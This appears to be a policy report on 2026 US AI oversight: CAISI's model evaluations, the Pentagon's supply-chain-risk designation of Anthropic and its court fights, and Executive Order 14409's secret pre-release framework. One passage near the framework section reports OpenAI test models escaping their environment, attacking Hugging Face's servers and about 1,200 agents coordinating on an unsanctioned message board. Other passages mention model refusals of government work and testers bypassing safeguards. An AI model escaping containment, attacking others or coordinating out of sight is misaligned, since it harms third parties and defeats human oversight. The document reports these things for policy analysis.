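CAISI's published findings include no recommendation to ban or restrict any of these models, and no restriction is publicly known to have followed from them. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies for a different reason. According to MeriTalk, the issue was whether the companies had used distillation to copy the abilities of American models. Whether a company did so does not determine whether its model is dangerous.

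A testing office also could not do much. It gets access to a model before release only if the developer consents, and once the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall all the copies. There may also be little time to act, as with Kimi K3. Moonshot made the model available on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The two institutes published their results on July 23, four days before that deadline, and neither could delay the release of the weights.

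The reports can still influence buyers. A federal agency or a bank choosing a model for its email agents would have good reason to read the hijacking results, but it is unknown whether many did. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000 percent between January 2025 and the first evaluation. Kimi K2 Thinking attracted few users, probably for reasons unrelated to CAISI.

### Unpublished results and the missing pass mark

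CAISI's more than 40 evaluations include tests of advanced models that their developers had not released by May 2026. NIST did not list the evaluations, so the public cannot tell how many models CAISI tested, how many of the tests concerned weapons, or whether a developer ever changed a release because of the results. Companies have a fair reason to want some secrecy, since a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same, but a list of models and test dates would not create that risk.

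The public has learned about American models mostly from the reports on Chinese ones. For example, CAISI's score for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench appeared in the GLM-5.2 report for comparison.

None of these reports sets a pass mark. They rank models against one another, and the ranking has had no automatic consequence. Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but a reader can't tell from this whether either model should worry the government. CAISI may apply some limit privately, but developers outside its agreements would have no way to know what it is.

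### Guidance on misuse and benchmarks

NIST's written guidance doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk either. Its main document on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, appeared as a draft in July 2024 and in revised form in January 2025. NIST presented it as a way to help developers evaluate and reduce risks. A developer who follows it predicts how people might misuse a planned model, measures the risk during development, and releases the model only once the risk is under control. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The document is therefore a reasonable checklist for a company that already wants to be careful, but it is of little use to an official deciding whether to intervene.

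In January 2026, CAISI released draft guidance on automated benchmarks. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the question, running it consistently and reporting the uncertainty. The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why this matters, since two seemingly honest sets of scores differed by six months. The guidance is voluntary and sets no score that a model must stay below.

NIST has also begun to address developers training models on test data. In July 2026 it launched AI Technology Evaluation, a program that will grade models on data developers can't get elsewhere, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

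AI agents remain hard to grade even with secret data. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the flight was booked will count the task as a success and miss any serious mistake the agent made in the process. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

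### Money and directors

CAISI gets $10 million a year. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much according to the Associated Press, and almost six times as much according to Transformer. In an April 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), members of the House asked appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work. OpenAI has also asked for more money for CAISI, which is unusual for a company whose products the office tests. OpenAI may prefer a technically competent tester to the alternatives.

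CAISI's staff have a good reputation and include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads CAISI's work on AI safety. Transformer notes, however, that in the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities but did not credit CAISI with any. CAISI may have reported vulnerabilities privately, in which case outsiders would not know about them.

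Leadership has been a worse problem than talent. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had only then realized he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while keeping his own job, and in November CAISI still had no permanent director.

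### The halt in published reports

In June 2026, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, Hindustan Times reported. CAISI could continue testing models internally. The order gave the National Security Agency the central role in classified testing. Some officials complained that the order created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

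CAISI still released its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the halt began. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8, although it cites Z.ai's market value on July 17. The AI Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models may explain why these reports were an exception. By November, according to the Associated Press, CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about the order to stop on June 26 (Budd, 2026). In August Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Lutnick why CAISI no longer had a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). CAISI's reports support his second point. The 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking measured political bias, but the reports on V4 Pro,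 GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not.

In October Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covered the whole department, not just its AI center.

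### The informal line to the White House

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. On October 12 The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a Commerce official as saying that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the office. In November two former officials described the arrangement to the Associated Press as informal.

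The White House's reason for the move was poor coordination with Commerce. Some evidence supports this. When the government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, CAISI appears to have tested Fable 5 only days before, and Transformer found little sign that the test results affected the decision. Officials closer to the president's advisers might at least be heard. Supporters also hope the move would bring the office more prominence and money.

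Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry or contradict the president. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public importance "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". No one has shown that the White House changed a test result. But Cairncross, one of the two men who would supervise the officials, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The public would probably not find out if he or anyone else overruled CAISI's testers.

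## The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of its systems. He acted after a dispute over contract terms and did not base the decision on any test of what Anthropic's models could do, although CAISI had a voluntary agreement to test them. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, winning in California and losing in Washington, where it has asked for a rehearing.

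### The dispute over two uses

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. It began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national-security customers, in March 2025 and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million that July. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found no record that the Pentagon had identified a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

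In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

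Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude is too risky to use, while using the Act would imply that the Pentagon needs it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

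At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement barred these companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

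Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

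### The requirements of the two statutes

Hegseth invoked 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress enacted in 2010 to protect military systems from tampering, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lin's order describes § 3252, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how § 4713 differs.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
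| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings, plus a "significant" supply-chain risk |
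| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |

Section 3252 also requires the secretary to consult procurement officials and tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The secretary may limit what he discloses about an exclusion, and the statute restricts court review when he does. In this case the government put its whole record on the public docket.

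A supplier has 60 days from the notice to contest an exclusion under § 4713 by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Neither definition of supply-chain risk depends on how capable the product is, so an AI model would not qualify just because it can design a weapon. Even a simple router could qualify if it had a hidden backdoor.

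### The Pentagon's evidence and Anthropic's reply

The Pentagon reasonably worried that Claude might refuse a task in battle, where soldiers need to know their software will work. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and nobody can inspect an AI model's parameters and list everything it will refuse to do. If Anthropic objected to a military use, it could train the next version to refuse it, and the Pentagon might find out only when a weapon failed to fire. Thayer (2026) defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

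The government cited three incidents. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. And in a December 2025 meeting, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans.

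Michael's memo also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not access it, shut it down, or see what users typed. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and dropped the claim. Anthropic also addressed two of the three incidents. In one, the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the military operation.

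The remaining risk was that Anthropic would tamper with a future model. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. This is a good but incomplete answer, because testers can easily miss a refusal that occurs only in one rare situation. But the same is true of any company's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI.

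Anthropic stood out because the Pentagon did not trust it. Michael blamed this partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A supplier that objects to how a buyer will use its product can reasonably make that buyer wary. But Anthropic objected openly and offered to leave, which is weak evidence that it would secretly sabotage its models.

### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation on March 26, then ruled against the government on August 27. She held that § 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking and that openly insisting on contract terms did not make Anthropic an adversary.

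Lin also faulted the Pentagon for not following the statute's procedures. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any, and his notices to Congress discussed none. One obvious alternative was an ordinary procurement decision to stop buying Claude. The risk assessment came from Michael, not from the under secretary for intelligence. The government argued that these errors were harmless, but Lin disagreed because fuller information might have changed the decision.

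Lin also found that Hegseth and the other officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a chance to respond beforehand when there was no emergency. She based the Fifth Amendment finding partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about the government's labeling of Hesai as a Chinese military company.

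The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers had already described a much narrower designation, under which contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software for a national-security system. Contractors who had read only Hegseth's post could not have known this. By then, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company with concerns.

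Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The appeals court ruling in Washington

The § 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a three-judge panel refused to suspend it on April 8. The panel weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

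On September 25, the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that a company "manipulates" a model under Section 4713 when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The statute therefore required no malice. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but considered them irrelevant to the definition.

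The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might fail when the military needed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but reasoned that the company had trained Claude and could supply new versions. The majority also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, even though Anthropic had since resolved them.

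The court rejected both constitutional claims. It reasoned that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI, and had satisfied due process by promptly explaining the exclusion and letting the company contest it afterwards. Hegseth had invoked the exception for urgent cases, which is hard to reconcile with giving the Pentagon's own offices 180 days to remove Claude, though a gradual withdrawal may have been safer.

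Anthropic's petition for rehearing says the majority excused the lack of earlier process because it would not have changed Hegseth's decision, in a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This reasoning makes sense if Anthropic had nothing new to tell him. But if the lack of process was harmless because Hegseth had already made up his mind, an official could weaken a company's right to be heard by refusing to reconsider.

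Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the ruling would let the secretary threaten any contractor that refused his demands, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Her concern is especially serious for AI companies because they all train their models to refuse some requests, and the majority's definition could cover ordinary safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The secretary would still have to find a significant risk and rule out milder measures, but this panel gave him wide latitude on both.

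### Deference, notice and the cases still open

The two rulings are partly compatible because they involve different statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, which requires an adversary. But the courts reached opposite conclusions on free speech and due process from much the same events.

The courts also deferred to the Pentagon to different degrees. Lin accepted that judges should defer on national security, but she wanted a concrete reason to suspect sabotage and checked whether officials had acted as if they suspected it. The majority in Washington asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had already questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

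For now, an American developer facing exclusion under § 4713 can expect an explanation and a chance to object, but the Pentagon may act first if it declares the matter urgent. Lin's ruling requires more under § 3252, including advance notice unless there is a real emergency. That does little to protect a company if the Pentagon can exclude it under § 4713 instead.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not ruled by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction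 had been on hold until the Washington panel ruled. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The Washington ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

### Why the designation does not measure capability

The Pentagon could have tested part of its concern by giving Claude Gov a set of lawful military tasks and counting the refusals, but Hegseth's record contained no such results. Such a test would have shown whether Claude was reliable enough to buy, but it would not have established whether Claude was dangerous.

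Michael's email of March 4, one day after the designation, shows that he was close to signing a contract with Anthropic and wanted a change in its wording. The Pentagon would apparently have accepted a model with the same abilities on the right terms, and it would have raised the same objection to a much weaker Anthropic model offered on the terms Hegseth rejected.

Claude's capabilities mostly increased the government's interest in using it. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed senior officials on it. Within weeks, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on two newer Anthropic models under a different law from the one used for the supply-chain risk designation.

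## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, makes a model's hacking ability the criterion for special federal attention. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then volunteer to let the government test it for up to 30 days and help choose which organizations get it first. The White House has not published the threshold or the framework for taking part, and in October 2026 it refused to release any of the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for it.

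### Mythos Preview and the abandoned May draft

The order followed reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. Anthropic had announced one such model, Mythos Preview, in April. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross helped lead the administration's response to the model and clashed at times with colleagues and the industry over how to increase oversight without burdensome regulation.

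A draft of the order that leaked in May had one part on cybersecurity and another on covered frontier models, with a voluntary framework and a 90-day window for developers to check in with the government, Gizmodo reported. The White House then pulled a version of the order after technology executives had already gathered there for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The text that Trump signed a few weeks later cut the window to 30 days.

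Thirty days is probably enough for a first round of hacking tests. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot made the model available. But 30 days is much too short for a controlled trial with human volunteers, or for following up a surprising result with new tests. The order limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities, the danger that evaluators can check fastest, so the short window is less of a problem than it would be for biology.

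### Section 3, clause by clause

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with testing in Section 3. That section gives three departments 60 days, until August 1, to set up the system: the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the director of the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (through the head of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

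Under Section 3(a), the departments must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model should become a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting several other officials. None of them is from the Commerce Department, although it has the government's most experienced public testing office.

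It is not quite clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides whether a particular model has passed it. Read strictly, the sentence gives him only the first decision and leaves open who makes the second. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as giving him both, which is plausible because the order names nobody else to make the second.

The departments may share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets officials choose the recipients. If the phrase covers only a model's results, a developer might learn its model's score but not the score that would have made it a covered model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) interprets the clause as also covering the threshold.

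Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, they could let the government use the model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". They could also work with the government to select those partners, with the stated aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

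Because of the word "other," the government counts as the first trusted partner, and its 30 days come before any outside organization gets the model. If the partners then have the model for a month before its release, the public waits up to two months. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access and no maximum for the partners' access.

Partner access shows that the administration uses the designation both to warn of risk and to give defenders early access to models that pass the threshold, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get similar help. Elsewhere the order directs Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

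Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That did not breach Section 3(c), because Commerce did not rely on Section 3.

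Trump cited no particular statute for the order, only his authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States. Biden needed the Defense Production Act because he compelled companies to report. A president needs much less legal authority to ask for cooperation, as long as companies really are free to refuse.

A law-firm analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation under Section 3 may prove close to mandatory, because a developer that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. This view has some force, because developers deciding whether to volunteer had just seen the Pentagon exclude Anthropic and Commerce restrict two of the company's models in spring 2026. But a licensing system normally has a legal penalty for releasing a product without permission, and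 Section 3 has none.

### What the order leaves undefined

A developer who read the whole order would still be unable to answer several basic questions about its own model:

- How capable is too capable? The order gives no score, names no test and describes no attack that a model must be able to carry out. It also does not say whether testers should first remove the model's safeguards.
- What evidence does the NSA need? The order does not say whether one success in ten attempts, like Kimi K3's on the simulated company network, would count, or whether the NSA may rely on a developer's own results.
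- Can the developer contest the decision? The order provides no notice, reasons or appeal. Under Section 5(c) it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that wanted to sue would need to find a claim in some other law.
- Who can be a trusted partner? The order gives the purpose of early access but no qualifications. It does not say who prevails if the developer and the government want different partners.
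- What happens after a bad result? Nothing in Section 3 obliges a developer to fix a problem or delay a release. Officials can try persuasion or turn to another law.
- What about other dangers? The benchmark does not cover biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or loss of control. A model that was unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen, but mediocre at hacking, would not be covered.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Companies that join get closer cooperation with security agencies, and may also have to answer more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. The details they hand over would give foreign spies another reason to break into federal systems.

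Executive orders often leave technical detail to the agencies. Biden's order, for example, left the guidance on red-team tests to NIST, which publishes its guidance. The White House, however, decided to keep Trump's framework private.

### The framework of August 2026

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios reported that the official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Section 3 calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework, and many policymakers had expected to read the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

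Officials presented the framework to selected companies the next day. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended. An article republished by the AI Now Institute also lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the participants. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that AI firms including these three had yet to see the details. They may have seen a draft without knowing what the final version would contain.

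The companies could not take the text with them, and Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) reports that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it. The companies were therefore essentially relying on memory, which is an awkward way to learn security requirements and makes it difficult for a company to show later that officials have departed from them.

Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed on the August 4 meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited the same day. By their account:

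- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk".
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them once their developers have released them.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, "employees" have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it.
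- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Axios did not specify whose employees would have limited access. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that sued for the framework, understands them in its court papers to be the developer's own. If that is right, a company that takes part could lose up to a month of ordinary work on its newest model. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product. Testing these versions makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

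The reported definition is hard to reconcile with the order. The order ties the label to a score on a classified cyber benchmark. The framework reportedly refers to national-security risks in general, which could include biological weapons, and excludes every open model, whatever its score. One of Axios' sources described the definition as the government telling companies, in effect, "you know what I mean". The NSA's threshold may make the definition more precise for companies that officials choose to tell. But the August announcement concerned the framework, and the official did not say whether the NSA had finished the benchmark. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote in September that the benchmark appeared to have missed its deadline.

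The exclusion of open-weight models is the most questionable choice in the reported text. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a test can change the outcome only before release. Mitchell reported that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering whether to add open-weight models.

Adding open models to the framework would bring in American developers but probably not Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". It works only on companies that want the US government's good will. Some defenders of the exclusion might also argue that a federal review would burden American open models while their Chinese competitors skipped it. That is a reasonable worry about competition, but it does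 not make an American open model safer to release untested.

The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release, according to Axios' September article. Such a process might be useful for incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's court papers, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research later found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A review that begins up to 30 days before the first outside release can easily come too late to prevent this kind of accident, because the models are already running inside the company.

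Axios reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The question matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models before release. If the US government's turn comes first, British testers might have to wait until it ends.

### The freedom-of-information suit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, which works against authoritarianism in the United States, filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the framework, the names of participating companies, and the legal basis of the program. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under another section of the order. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director answered within ten days, and it said only that it would need more than 20 days.

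Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify, and that companies left out cannot know why. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asks the judge to order the agencies to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the group argues that documents produced at the usual pace of litigation would arrive after several more models had gone through the secret review.

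If Protect Democracy won everything it asked for, developers would learn how a company enters the process, what it has to agree to and how the government picks partners. They still would not learn how capable a model must be to count as a security risk, because Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

AI policy advocates also urged Trump to release the framework, in a letter dated September 9 and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right joined the letter, according to Semafor. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accused Trump of "completely failing to keep us safe from the dangers of AI", as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary arrangement with a mandatory NSA review.

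In mid-September, under an agreement with the government, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the text of the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index the government had to provide.

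| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

In the index, the government said it withheld the messages because the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Selection therefore seems to start with the developers' existing customers. This quickly finds organizations that can use a model, but it may leave out a small hospital or volunteer software project that has never bought anything from a developer.

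Officials were clearing partners for a "covered model" by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework and before the deadline for setting the threshold. That same week, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. The NSA may have had a working threshold by then, officials may have treated models as covered without one, or whoever wrote the index may have applied the label afterwards.

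The only record the government identified on legal authority was the May 24 draft order, which includes discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

### The grounds for refusal

Exemption 1 protects national-security secrets, but only in records that officials have properly classified. The government wrote in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". In August, however, a White House official had defended keeping the framework private with a remark about unclassified material, which Protect Democracy took as an admission that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless. The text may also contain classified passages about the benchmark. That would normally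 be a reason to black out those passages and release the rest, but the government says it cannot usefully separate them.

Some of the secrecy has plausible reasons. A description of where covered models are kept during review and who can access them could help someone steal one. TechRadar reported that the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information. It is much harder to see what harm would come from confirming newspapers' August reports that open models are excluded.

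The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3, which covers information that another law keeps secret. The Act protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government and each other, so it seems an odd fit for a framework that the government wrote itself. Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, is the most natural claim, since a customer list is a standard example of information a company would keep from competitors.

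The government's claim under Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The claim fits the May draft well. It fits the framework less clearly, because the White House had declared the framework complete and shown it to the companies it applied to, so it was no longer just internal advice. However, the privilege for presidential communications can cover finished documents, and the government may be relying on that.

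In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims. Judges usually defer to the government when it invokes national security, but they can demand a more detailed explanation or read the documents privately. By early December, the White House had still not published the framework, and no copy had leaked.

Cairncross, who carried out the order, lost his job in November, and Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. A person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal, in the article Hindustan Times republished, that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Davies has held senior cybersecurity posts at large companies. She could publish a redacted framework without waiting for a judge, but nothing suggests that she plans to.

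### Outside assessors and published partner criteria

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, published a proposal in October that would leave the benchmark classified. The federation argues that no technically qualified outsider can catch mistakes, because the NSA director both sets and applies the standard. Benchmarks can easily contain mistakes. CAISI's published scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench differed between two reports in the same month, and readers could notice this because both reports were public. If the NSA had a similar discrepancy close to its threshold, whether a model was covered might depend on the test setup, and the developer would probably never find out.

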